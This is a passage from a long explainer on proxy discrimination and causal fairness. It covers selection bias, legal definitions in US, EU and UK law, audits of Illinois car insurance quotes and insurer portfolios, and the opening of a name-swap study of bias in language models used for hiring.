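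The ranges also leave out the most extreme 5% of results, so they aren't worst-case limits. How often an extreme result appears depends partly on how the method samples the hidden variables. Using the highest and lowest results instead approximates the worst case and gives even wider ranges.

### Who gets into the data

Lenders have repayment records only for people who were given loans. A simpler version of the example, without neighbourhood, shows the effect this can have. Savings are X = A + N_X, where A and N_X are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and past lenders approved only people whose savings weren't negative.

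| A | N_X | Savings | In the records? | X − 0.5A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | Yes | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | No | |

A and N_X are independent in the population but not in the records, because everyone from the poorer group who got a loan had N_X = +1. The groups' average savings are 2 apart in the population but only 1 apart in the records. A lender who wants a counterfactually fair predictor will therefore subtract 0.5A instead of A.

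This predictor gives both groups in the records an average of 0.5, so it satisfies demographic parity there. But the approved member of the poorer group gets 0.5 and would have got 1.5 in the other group. Selection distorts the estimate of β in a similar way, since borrowers from low-scoring neighbourhoods needed some other advantage to be approved.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this problem is widespread. Most causal fairness models assume that nothing confounds the protected attribute and that the noise terms are independent. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, they would have looked, on average, like its actual members. Randomized trials achieve this by assigning people to groups by chance. For law-school applicants, ignorability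 would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and sat the LSAT, and would have matched, on average, the women who actually applied. But in the 1950s, many of these men would not have gone to college if they had been born female.

In another example, a severe disability halves the time a student can work. Someone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. Under the usual causal model, their counterfactual is an average applicant without a disability, so a predictor that is "fair" under this model gives them no credit for what they overcame.

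Fawkes and colleagues assume that sex at birth is close to random in the general population and ask when ignorability would still hold in a selected dataset. It holds if the dataset includes everyone or a random sample of people. Otherwise, it generally requires effects that cancel exactly. If sex and the features both affect who is selected, the ratio of each person's chance of selection as a man to their chance as a woman must equal the ratio of men's overall selection rate to women's.

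The Adult dataset can't satisfy this condition. It includes everyone in the source census data who met certain rules, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year, and women were less than half as likely as men to meet them. A woman who met the rules was certain to be included, so as a man she would have needed an inclusion probability of about 2.1, which is impossible. The usual models therefore can't give the right counterfactuals for sex in this dataset, whatever the true graph is. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings a predictor built to be counterfactually fair will guarantee only demographic parity. Path-specific methods have the same problem, including two early ones that their inventors tested on the Adult data.

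### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The methods above allow for errors in the graph, but some critics argue that race and sex shouldn't appear in it as causes at all. The statistician Paul Holland made an early version of this objection when he held that there is "no causation without manipulation". Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, reply that it is enough to consider the hypothetical case in which a person belonged to a different group, even if nobody can change that person's race or sex.

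Issa Kohler-Hausmann, both alone and in a 2020 paper with Lily Hu, argues that social categories are made up of the features that causal graphs draw as their effects. Scoring more goals is what winning a football match means, so winning doesn't cause a team to have scored more. Similarly, living in segregated neighbourhoods and inheriting less may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a particular society. If so, A → P and A → X are not causal arrows, and the hypothetical in which A changes while everything else about the applicant stays the same has no clear meaning.

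Traag and Waltman accept that it is hard to say whether a man's clothes, hairstyle and jewellery should also change when we imagine him as a woman. They have no definitive answer, but they don't think researchers should give up studying gender or racial bias because of it. They also point out that the problem isn't confined to people, since it is equally unclear what else would change about a research paper if it were more interdisciplinary.

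Fawkes and colleagues describe a dilemma for race. In many Western countries, a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. If race includes these family circumstances, it is unclear what a counterfactual change of race would mean. If race is separate from them, they are correlated with it without being caused by it, and ignorability fails. Kusner and colleagues suggest protecting the parents' race as well, but the same problem then arises for the parents.

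One response is to intervene on something other than race, such as the neighbourhood score or the race that a decision-maker perceives. This largely preserves the interventional definition of proxy discrimination, which never requires changing anyone's race. The lender may still use A to estimate β, but only as a recorded label for comparing people within the same group. The definition of a proxy would have to change slightly, from a variable that A affects to one associated with A. The critics could still object if the proxy is part of the racial category. Changing one applicant's address seems coherent, but it is less clear that a society could end racial segregation without changing its racial categories.

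Perceived race is less helpful for the path-specific methods. It can explain a direct effect on a decision, such as an employer's reaction to a name, but a lender's perception can't affect savings and schooling that came before the application. Fawkes and colleagues make a related point about sex. If an applicant's sex were different only at the moment of applying, their recorded sex should change but their earlier grades and test scores should not. By that test, any unaware predictor is fair, including R = X, which would still have a gap of 1.5.

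Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed another reading in 2014, in which the "effect" of race is a contrast between groups. In the lending example, average savings differ by 1.5 for each unit of A. If both groups had the same distribution of neighbourhood scores, the difference would shrink to 1. This reading requires an intervention on neighbourhoods but not on race. It gives the path-specific predictor X − 0.5A a group-level meaning, because subtracting 0.5A removes the part of the gap that equal neighbourhoods would close. The lender still has to estimate β correctly. If money from parents went unrecorded, the lender would conclude that equal neighbourhoods would close 1 of the 1.5 gap, when they would close only 0.5.

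The discrimination-free price needs neither reply, provided that the insurer relies on Lindholm and colleagues' statistical definition, which doesn't require A to cause anything.

Counterfactual fairness gains the least because it concerns what would have happened to a particular person, which a contrast between groups can't establish. A lender who accepts the critics' argument can still use X − 1.5A to equalize the groups' average predictions, but can't claim that each applicant would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to the other group.

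## Which features count as proxies in philosophy and law

Even a lender who is sure of the causal graph has to decide which variables in it are proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as any variable that the protected attribute affects and that someone chooses to label a proxy. They don't explain how to choose, though the choice changes the remedy. If the lender labels neighbourhood a proxy, the remedy is to subtract half the neighbourhood score from savings. If the lender labels savings a proxy instead, predictions must not respond to savings, so the lender has to predict repayment from the neighbourhood score alone.

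### Rival definitions

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that selects applicants for a software job using their college major and years of programming experience. The model gives experience a large weight and major almost none, but software students start programming earlier than other students, so major affects experience. Suppose gender also affects what people study, and someone labels major a proxy for gender. The model then discriminates by proxy in the interventional sense, because changing applicants' majors would change their experience and therefore their scores.

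Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, would ask why major is useful to the employer. They count a practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from the fact that it disproportionately harms a protected group. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk. It is not a proxy for race, even though the higher price falls mainly on African Americans, because it would probably predict claims as well as before if the insurer knew each applicant's race.

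Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that this test misses lenders who turn down Black and Latino applicants because of their postcodes. Postcode also reflects wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment if the lender knew everyone's race. But Hellman takes the test to require all of a feature's predictive power to come from its link with the group, whereas Prince and Schwarcz require only part of it to. When the lender in the running example can't see savings, adding group membership to the model halves the weight on the neighbourhood score, from 1 to 0.5. The score is then a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's wording but not on Hellman's reading of it. The objection is stronger if adding race leaves the weight on postcode unchanged, because postcode then doesn't count as a proxy on either version, however many Black and Latino applicants the lender turns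 down.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) search inside the model for proxies and don't need a causal graph. They look for any intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output when the other inputs stay fixed. In one of their examples, a bank decides on home loans using the applicant's postcode and apparent interest in borrowing.

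| Applicant's postcode | High interest | Low interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black area | Refuse | Approve |
| Mostly white area | Approve | Refuse |

Interest in a loan is unrelated to race. If half of the applicants in each area show high interest, the bank approves half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. But the Black applicants it approves are the ones least likely to take up a loan. Datta and colleagues detect this because one step of the model checks whether the postcode is in a mostly Black area, and the result changes the decision. A bank that refused applicants from one mostly Black area and one mostly white area would pass their test. Its model would have the information to infer race, but its check on postcodes would not separate the races.

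The calculation and the attribute must each predict the other. Without this requirement, the full set of inputs to almost any large model would count as a proxy, because together they reveal the attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the requirement gives an odd result in a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women. A person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal which locker they use, so the locker number doesn't count as a proxy. Datta and colleagues answered that a model could use the locker number to work out the changing room, which is a proxy.

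Datta and colleagues' method finds candidate proxies and shows where they enter the model, but someone must still judge whether each use is acceptable, a choice that Kilbertus and colleagues also left open. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that seem reasonable. Their result therefore also depends on how the model is written, and two programs that make identical decisions can get different results.

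Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, reject the requirement that the protected attribute affect the proxy. The religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent proxy for the applicant's religion, but it is a cause of the applicant's religion, not an effect. They also imagine a bank that records which religious holidays people mention on social media. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's own model has no arrow between the two, and its designers may not know that the model uses holidays.

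They propose that a regulator first decide which inputs to allow, much as Kilbertus and colleagues choose resolving variables. The other inputs must not reveal more about the protected attribute than the allowed inputs do, apart from a small tolerance. The regulator has to check combinations of inputs. For example, suppose that in a group of 100 men and 100 women, half of each sex earn a high salary and half of each sex own a pet. All the high-earning men and none of the low-earning men own pets, while pet ownership among women is unrelated to salary. Neither salary nor pet ownership alone reveals anything about sex, but two-thirds of the high earners with pets are men, and all the high earners without pets are women.

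Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, define proxies by logic instead of correlation. They start from background knowledge: rules that every real person satisfies. One feature is a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first is enough to deduce the value of the second. The German Credit data, for example, contain no single woman who wanted a loan to buy a car, so among single applicants, "wants a car" implies "male". If a lender approves someone because of his age, savings, last loan, single status and wish to buy a car, the explanation doesn't mention gender but applies only to men.

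This definition shows a weakness in checking only whether a model uses gender. If all the single car buyers in the data are men, a rule that favours single car buyers treats everyone in the data the same way as a rule that favours single male car buyers, although only the second refers to gender. But the definition requires certainty, so a feature that reveals gender 99% of the time doesn't count as a proxy. It also treats a gap in the data as a fact about the world, although a single woman could apply for a car loan tomorrow.

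Applied to college major in the hiring model, the definitions give different answers.

| Definition | Is major a problem? |
|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, if someone labels it a proxy, because it affects experience |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Not if it predicts performance equally well once gender is known |
| Datta and colleagues | Hardly, because the model gives it almost no weight |
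| Chockler and Halpern | Yes, if it reveals more about gender than experience does and the regulator hasn't allowed it |
| Sonna and Grastien | Only if some combination of major and other facts occurs for just one gender |

Tschantz compared most of the definitions then in use and concluded that none is the correct one. They combine different elements, such as how well a feature can recreate the protected attribute, whether the model uses it, and whether the groups end up with different results. Correlation alone is too broad a criterion. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be strange to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Tschantz thinks that any precise definition will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification, and that "proxy discrimination" works best as a name for a cluster of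 related concerns. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, in the *California Law Review*, similarly finds that every approach to defining a racial proxy relies on some assumption about how race and the proxy are related.

### The hard proxy problem

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson separates two problems. The practical one is that when a lender bans one proxy, the model uses another. The "hard proxy problem" is to explain what makes a feature a proxy for a protected group. Johnson had already argued in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information, which makes it difficult to identify.

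According to Hellman, Johnson considers a feature a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. Suppose schools once kept girls out of computing classes, and women are still less likely to study computer science as a result. An employer who selects by major is then using a proxy for gender, whatever the employer intends. Johnson doesn't require the feature to correlate with the group today.

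Johnson's account explains why postcode seems suspect where past discrimination produced segregated housing, but it explains the Facebook group much less well. People with a genetic risk of cancer would look for others in the same position even in a society that had never discriminated against them. The account therefore implies that an insurer who charges them more for joining is probably not using a proxy for genetic information, although this is one of the clearest cases of a proxy. Hellman adds that Johnson relies on which cases feel morally dubious to work out what a proxy is. The theory is meant to describe what a feature stands for, but it may instead identify which features people should object to.

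Hellman thinks that when people ask whether a feature is a proxy for race, they care about whether the law or morality should treat decisions based on that feature as if they were based on race. This is a moral question, and the answer depends on two further questions.

The first question is what counts as discrimination. On one view, a person discriminates by race only if race is among their reasons for acting. Models have no such reasons, so on this view they would almost never count as using proxies unless someone told them to. On the other view, race only has to cause the decision, even unconsciously or through another feature. The second question is why the law protects race and sex but not, say, the first letter of a surname.

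Hellman accepts the causal view and thinks these traits are protected because treating people differently on the basis of such traits is especially likely to demean them. A feature is then a proxy if the protected trait is among its causes and using the feature conveys a similar message to using the trait. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as rejecting women, so attendance there is a proxy for sex. Whether an applicant's parents went to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university favours applicants whose parents didn't go in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcode is a less clear case, but Hellman considers it a plausible proxy for race because people know the history of lenders refusing loans by area.

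Models often rely on combinations of features that have no social meaning. If a lender's model recovers race from forty browsing habits, nobody will recognise those habits as standing for race, so using them can hardly demean anyone in the way Hellman describes, even though applicants lose the same loans as they would with an obvious proxy. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whose work Tschantz discusses, hesitate to condemn proxy use while it stays hidden, partly because hidden discrimination can't reinforce prejudice. But Prince and Schwarcz think that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent bad outcomes for the protected group, which would make an unrecognisable proxy as bad as an obvious one.

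Hellman offers these views about discrimination as an illustration and doesn't defend them in the paper. Hellman's explanation of why the problem is hard is that someone who answers the two questions differently will get a different list of proxies.

### Treatment and impact

Courts mostly work with two categories of discrimination. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. EU and UK law call the corresponding categories direct and indirect discrimination. An employer or lender can defend a rule with unequal effects by showing a good enough reason for it. EU law allows almost no such defence for direct discrimination, so the category a proxy falls into largely determines whether its use can be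 justified.

US law defines disparate treatment narrowly. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs. Almost 98% of veterans were men. The court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen it "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have therefore assumed that a model without protected attributes avoids disparate treatment unless someone picked its features to disadvantage a group.

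Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected for all of them. A federal court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. Those claims were still pending when Swisher (2026) discussed the case in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*.

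Disparate impact claims don't require intent, but they are hard to apply to predictive models. The person suing generally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, and a model may combine a hundred features, none of which is responsible alone. Employers can then argue business necessity, meaning that they need the practice for a legitimate purpose. Prince and Schwarcz expect this defence to succeed often, because a model selects features for their ability to predict what the employer wants to know. Grimmelmann and Westreich argue for a stricter test, under which an employer would have to explain why its model's scores predict good work, not just show a correlation.

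Swisher proposes that the law presume discrimination if the mutual information between a model's output and a protected attribute exceeds a set threshold, so that no one has to identify which feature is the proxy. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

Such a threshold is a relaxed form of demographic parity and has the same weaknesses when used to test for proxies. It might flag the insurer from an earlier example that prices by age and whose male customers are older, although the insurer gains nothing by inferring gender. It would clear the bank that offers loans to Black applicants who don't want them, because its approvals are independent of race.

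### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Weerts and colleagues argue that some models discriminate directly, which is the more serious violation of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a criterion can be so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using it amounts to using the characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to employ someone because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, even without proof of an intention to disadvantage women.

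The question of whether a feature is a proxy can be divided into two parts, using terms adapted from Tschantz. Proxy capacity is the link between the criterion and the protected characteristic. For direct discrimination, this link has to be "inextricable". Proxy use means that the model applies the criterion and, as a result, someone in the protected group is treated worse. A model that could infer skin colour from a photograph has proxy capacity, but it discriminates by proxy only if it uses that information to someone's disadvantage.

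UK judges have addressed how closely a proxy must match a protected trait for its use to be direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age didn't. The policy discriminated directly because everyone it disadvantaged was a man, even though most men were unaffected.

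The EU court has been somewhat more flexible. In 2021 it held that an employer who bans all visible signs of belief doesn't discriminate directly, because anyone may have a belief. Banning only large signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require head coverings. That ban would also cover a large political badge, so the people it disadvantages don't all share a religion.

The common thread, according to Weerts and colleagues, is whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" their protected characteristic. A man of 62 would have had free entry but for his sex. They conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They admit that no court has expressly said so.

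The "but for" test may classify more features as inextricable proxies than intended. In the lending example, every applicant would have had a different neighbourhood score but for their group. Read literally, the test would therefore make neighbourhood an inextricable proxy and leave little for indirect discrimination to cover. The UK test avoids this because people from both groups live in low-scoring areas, so a lender who penalizes low scores doesn't disadvantage only one group. Under that test, using neighbourhood falls under indirect discrimination, and the lender can try to justify it.

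Several features together may form an inextricable proxy even if none does alone. Suppose a school used to admit only boys, so all its former pupils over fifty are men. Having attended the school and being over fifty are each weak evidence of an applicant's sex, but together they show that the applicant is a man. A model can learn combinations like this without its developers noticing, and it is unclear how complicated a combination courts will accept as a proxy.

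Standard measures of association can miss even simple proxies. The Adult income data record each person's relationship to the head of the household. Weerts and colleagues found that 19,715 men and one woman had the value "husband", while 2,328 women and three men had the value "wife". Yet the mutual information between this feature and sex was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the other values, such as "not in family", were common among both sexes. A feature can also be wrongly taken for a proxy. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is too few people to establish a rule, and the EU court has held that a country of birth doesn't by itself imply an ethnic origin.

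Proxy use requires the criterion to have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the only reason. A UK tribunal rejected a sex discrimination claim from a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that she wouldn't have been dismissed if she had been a man, but the tribunal found that her sex was only part of the background.

US law leaves some room for this kind of reasoning. Hellman cites an appeals court that used an employer's refusal to hire wheelchair users as an example of "constructive" disparate treatment, where a seemingly neutral criterion is so closely linked to disability that a court might treat the two alike.

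### Whether the cure is unlawful

Some of the corrections described earlier, such as X − 0.5A and X − 1.5A, treat applicants differently by group, which may be unlawful even though the purpose is fairness. Regulation B prohibits them for race in US credit scoring. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers may not use gender to set premiums, although gender helps predict claims.

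The discrimination-free price and X − 0.5P need the protected attribute only for training, if at all, so they don't treat applicants with the same features differently. Tschantz mentions the idea that training on a protected attribute may be acceptable even where classifying with it is not, but doesn't pursue it. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could go further and require firms to collect protected attributes and use models that isolate the predictive power of everything else. Under Chockler and Halpern's scheme, banks would also have to ask applicants for their protected attributes.

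A lender that trains this way might still face the objection that it chose a neutral-looking formula for its effect on racial groups. US universities face the same objection. In 2023 the Supreme Court stopped them from giving preference by race, and some might now favour first-generation students partly to keep their classes diverse. In July 2025 the US Attorney General advised recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria acting as proxies are illegal if they are intended to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Legal scholars disagree about this, and Hellman is among those who think such policies can be lawful.

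On the Attorney General's view, X − 1.5P looks especially vulnerable, because the only reason to penalize good neighbourhoods so heavily is to equalize the groups' average predictions. Averaging group membership out of a model is easier to defend, because its purpose is to stop the model from using race, not to equalize those averages. But a court that objected to any formula designed with racial data might reject both.

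### The law at the end of 2026

An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, but it could not repeal the statutes on which that liability is based. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that rules with unjustified disparate impacts remain illegal under federal and state law. The guidance creates no new obligations and comes from one side of a political dispute, but it makes clear that these states intend to keep enforcing the law, as Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. Private claims such as Mobley's don't depend on federal agencies either.

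A lender who uses a neighbourhood score therefore faces less risk of federal action than before April 2025, but may still have to justify the score to a state or a court, even if race is not an input to the model.

A Colorado law passed in 2021 bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex and other characteristics. Using data that correlates with race violates the law only if it also leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for a racial group, beyond what the data's reasonable connection to losses and costs would explain. A 2024 circular letter from New York's insurance regulator is closer to ordinary disparate impact law. It asks insurers to check for disproportionate effects, justify any they find and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Under either approach, an insurer may keep a feature that correlates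 with race if it can justify using it to set prices.

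## Proxy effects measured in insurance, lending and language models

An auditor can test whether a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute by fitting the same regression with and without the attribute and measuring how much the feature's coefficient changes. Huang and Hooker recount that the US Federal Trade Commission used this idea in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores were a proxy for race. Colorado's insurance regulator included the test in a 2023 draft rule, which treats any change in the coefficient as a sign of possible unfair discrimination.

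### The coefficient-shift test

The shift is the omitted-variable bias described earlier, which doubled the weight on the neighbourhood score P when the lender predicted repayment from P alone.

Outside auditors rarely have data on repayments or claims, but they can often collect a company's prices. Huang and Hooker therefore regress the price instead of the outcome, which changes what the test can detect. The table shows what an auditor would find by regressing four of the lender's possible predictions, first on P alone and then on P and A.

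| Prediction R | Coefficient on P without A | Coefficient on P with A | Shift | Effect of do(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| X − 0.5P | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Half of the weight in R = P is omitted-variable bias, but the shift is zero because P already accounts for the whole prediction and A adds nothing. The shift is largest for X − 0.5P, the only prediction in the table that doesn't respond to neighbourhood. When the regression is on prices, a shift means that the auditor's regression omits a component of the price that is associated with the group. In the last two rows, that component is savings.

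The coefficient on the neighbourhood score P with A included is more useful here because it equals the effect of do(P) on the prediction. This equality holds only because nothing apart from A confounds P and the prediction.

### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied the test to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, which ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in 2017. The 31,382 quotes cover 923 zip codes and are all for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Each insurer's quotes therefore differ only by zip code.

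The protected attribute, A, also describes zip codes rather than individual people. It is 1 if at least half of a zip code's residents are non-white, which is true of 104 zip codes. The average premium was $482 in those zip codes and $356 elsewhere, a 35.5% difference, while the average cost of claims per insured vehicle was only 11.6% higher. Huang and Hooker test this claims cost, a state figure, as a possible proxy. It is the only rating variable in the public data.

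An insurer's formula always gives the same driver the same quote. The part of each price that an auditor's regression can't explain therefore exists because the regression is simpler than the formula, and it may be systematically larger in some areas than in others. Ordinary standard errors treat this part as random noise. When Huang and Hooker estimated the price gap between areas without that assumption, the standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the ordinary ones.

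For the coefficient shift, the correction is much larger. Write φ for the coefficient on claims cost without A, and φ′ for the coefficient with A. The variance of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′)

By leaving out the last term, the standard formula treats the two regressions as if they used separate samples. They use the same prices, so a different sample of zip codes that raised one coefficient would usually raise the other too, and the difference between them would change much less than either. For one insurer, Farmers Automobile, adding A reduced the coefficient by 22.2%. The correction lowers the standard error of that shift from 0.0253 to 0.0022, so the shift is 12.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.1, which puts it above the significance cut-off of 1.645.

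By the standard formula, none of the 34 insurers has a significant shift. After the correction all 34 do, and for 16 of them the shift is also larger than 10%, the minimum that Huang and Hooker require before they flag an insurer. (Two passages of the paper give 17, but its full results list 16.)

The 34 significant results are less independent than they look. By the omitted-variable formula, each insurer's shift is its coefficient on A multiplied by the slope for predicting A from claims cost. That slope depends only on the zip codes, which are nearly the same for every insurer. In the published results, the shift is between 0.09 and 0.10 times the coefficient on A for all 34 insurers. The proxy test therefore mostly repeats the finding that every insurer charges more in minority areas than in other areas with similar claims costs.

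The 10% rule can also flag an insurer with a small price gap and miss one with a larger gap. It compares the shift with the insurer's own coefficient on claims cost, so a small absolute shift can flag an insurer whose prices hardly follow claims cost. USAA Casualty charges about $35 a year more in minority areas, one of the smallest gaps, but the rule flags it because its shift is 11.5%. The rule does not flag State Farm Mutual, which charges $92 more, because its shift is 7.4%. Huang and Hooker say that the 10% threshold is their own judgement and that auditors should set the figure in advance.

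The price gap is the stronger result. After adjusting for claims cost and for whether an area is in Chicago, Huang and Hooker find that minority areas pay $34 to $158 more a year, depending on the insurer. In their equivalence test, an insurer passes only if there is enough evidence that its gap is within a set tolerance. An insurer with too little data is rated "insufficient information" instead of passing. All 34 insurers failed because every gap was clearly above 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. Half would have met the other, looser limit, which allows a ratio of up to 1.25 between average prices.

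The data can't show why the gap exists. They include the racial make-up of each zip code but not the race of any individual. The claims costs date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The insurance industry also objected that a state average poorly represents each insurer's own claims. The regression compares areas that may differ in traffic, repair costs and much else, whereas an intervention would change one thing about an area and record the new quote. Claims cost is also a strange candidate for a proxy, since it is close to what an insurer is supposed to charge for.

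### Direct and proxy effects for each customer

An insurer that has its own model and data can measure proxying one customer at a time. Abootalebi and colleagues do this with a function that uses two sets of features, x and x′:

ν(x, x′) = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] × Pr(A = a | X = x′)

The price is an average of what the customer would be expected to cost as a member of each group, weighted by how likely each group is. The features x determine the expected costs, and a second copy of them, x′, determines the probabilities. When x and x′ are the same, the average is the unaware price. Changing a feature only in x gives its direct effect on the price, and changing it only in x′ gives its proxy effect.

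The two effects add up to the total for a small change, but for a larger one the split depends on which set changes first. In the earlier smoker example, the unaware price is 0.053 claims higher for smokers than for non-smokers. If x changes first, 0.013 of this difference is direct and 0.040 is proxy. If x′ changes first, the figures are 0.024 and 0.030. Abootalebi and colleagues avoid choosing an order by changing both gradually and together, which would attribute about 0.035 to proxying.

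The method was tested on two real portfolios, with gender as the protected attribute. The first contains about 100,000 car insurance policies. Women's expected claims were 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and older customers were slightly less likely to be women, so greater age is weak evidence that a customer is a man. Near the portfolio average, the fitted models imply that each additional year of age lowers the chance that a customer is a woman by about a quarter of a percentage point. This proxy effect alone raises the price by less than 0.1% per year of age. The direct effect of age was much larger at nearly every age.

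Abootalebi and colleagues then simulated a portfolio in which gender depended about ten times as strongly on age. The proxy effects also grew about tenfold, but direct effects still dominated.

The second portfolio has about 172,600 records from a European insurer that did not disclose what its eleven rating factors mean. Women had 7.7% more claims than similar men, and the factors predicted gender poorly, with an AUC of 0.62. Abootalebi and colleagues changed one factor at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium. The proxy effect was 0.24% at the median and 1.1% at the 95th percentile.

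The two kinds of effect can also offset each other. One category in the European data was associated with fewer claims, but its customers were more likely to be women, so proxying slightly reduced their discount. Deleting gender can therefore shrink some price differences.

Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalizing from these weak effects, which depend on the product and who buys it. Other research they cite found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in a car insurance portfolio. A small average can also hide larger effects on some people. They therefore suggest that an insurer look more closely at customers for whom proxying is at least a fifth as large as the direct effect and the price changes by more than 1% for each year of age.

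### What a single feature reveals

Sharma uses a simpler test of whether any range of a feature's values reveals group membership. The test sorts people by the feature, divides them into, say, ten ranges, and finds the range with the highest share of group members. If that share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy.

The threshold depends on how common the group is. Suppose a lender counted a feature as a proxy only when some range was 95% one group. For a group that makes up half the population, values in that range would have to be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be 614 times as common, so small groups would get much less protection. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, B, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

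T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of people, T is 83%.

Searching for the range of a feature's values that best reveals group membership can find proxies that averages over all values miss. In one simulated feature, members of a group were concentrated in a single narrow range, where they made up 86% of people. Yet the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

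Sharma's remedy, described in the earlier section on interventions, adds to the proxy a correction calculated from the applicant's other features. For simulated proxies that were useful for prediction, the correction kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deleting the proxy would have lost, and all the corrected proxies passed the test.

Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which included 11.7% of all the people but about 30% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC by 0.010. One version of the correction lowered the group's highest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution to accuracy.

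Education counts as a proxy here only because Sharma set B to 3. With B set to 19, as in the simulations, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed easily. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender.

A more basic weakness is that the correction is a fixed function of features that the lender's model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract it and recover the original proxy. This may partly explain why so much of the accuracy remains. Sharma acknowledges that the test is applied to one feature at a time, and that features that pass individually can still reveal the group together. Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

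### Changing a name in front of a language model

Sharma suggests that lenders could screen the text going into a language model in the same way, since a name, a college or a dialect may act as a proxy. Sharma cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. A screening program could detect text that contains a proxy and rewrite it, but Sharma hasn't tried this, and little is known about how well rewriting preserves meaning.

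Names are the easiest cue to study because a researcher can change the name on an application and leave everything else the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. A similar experiment compared men's and women's names.

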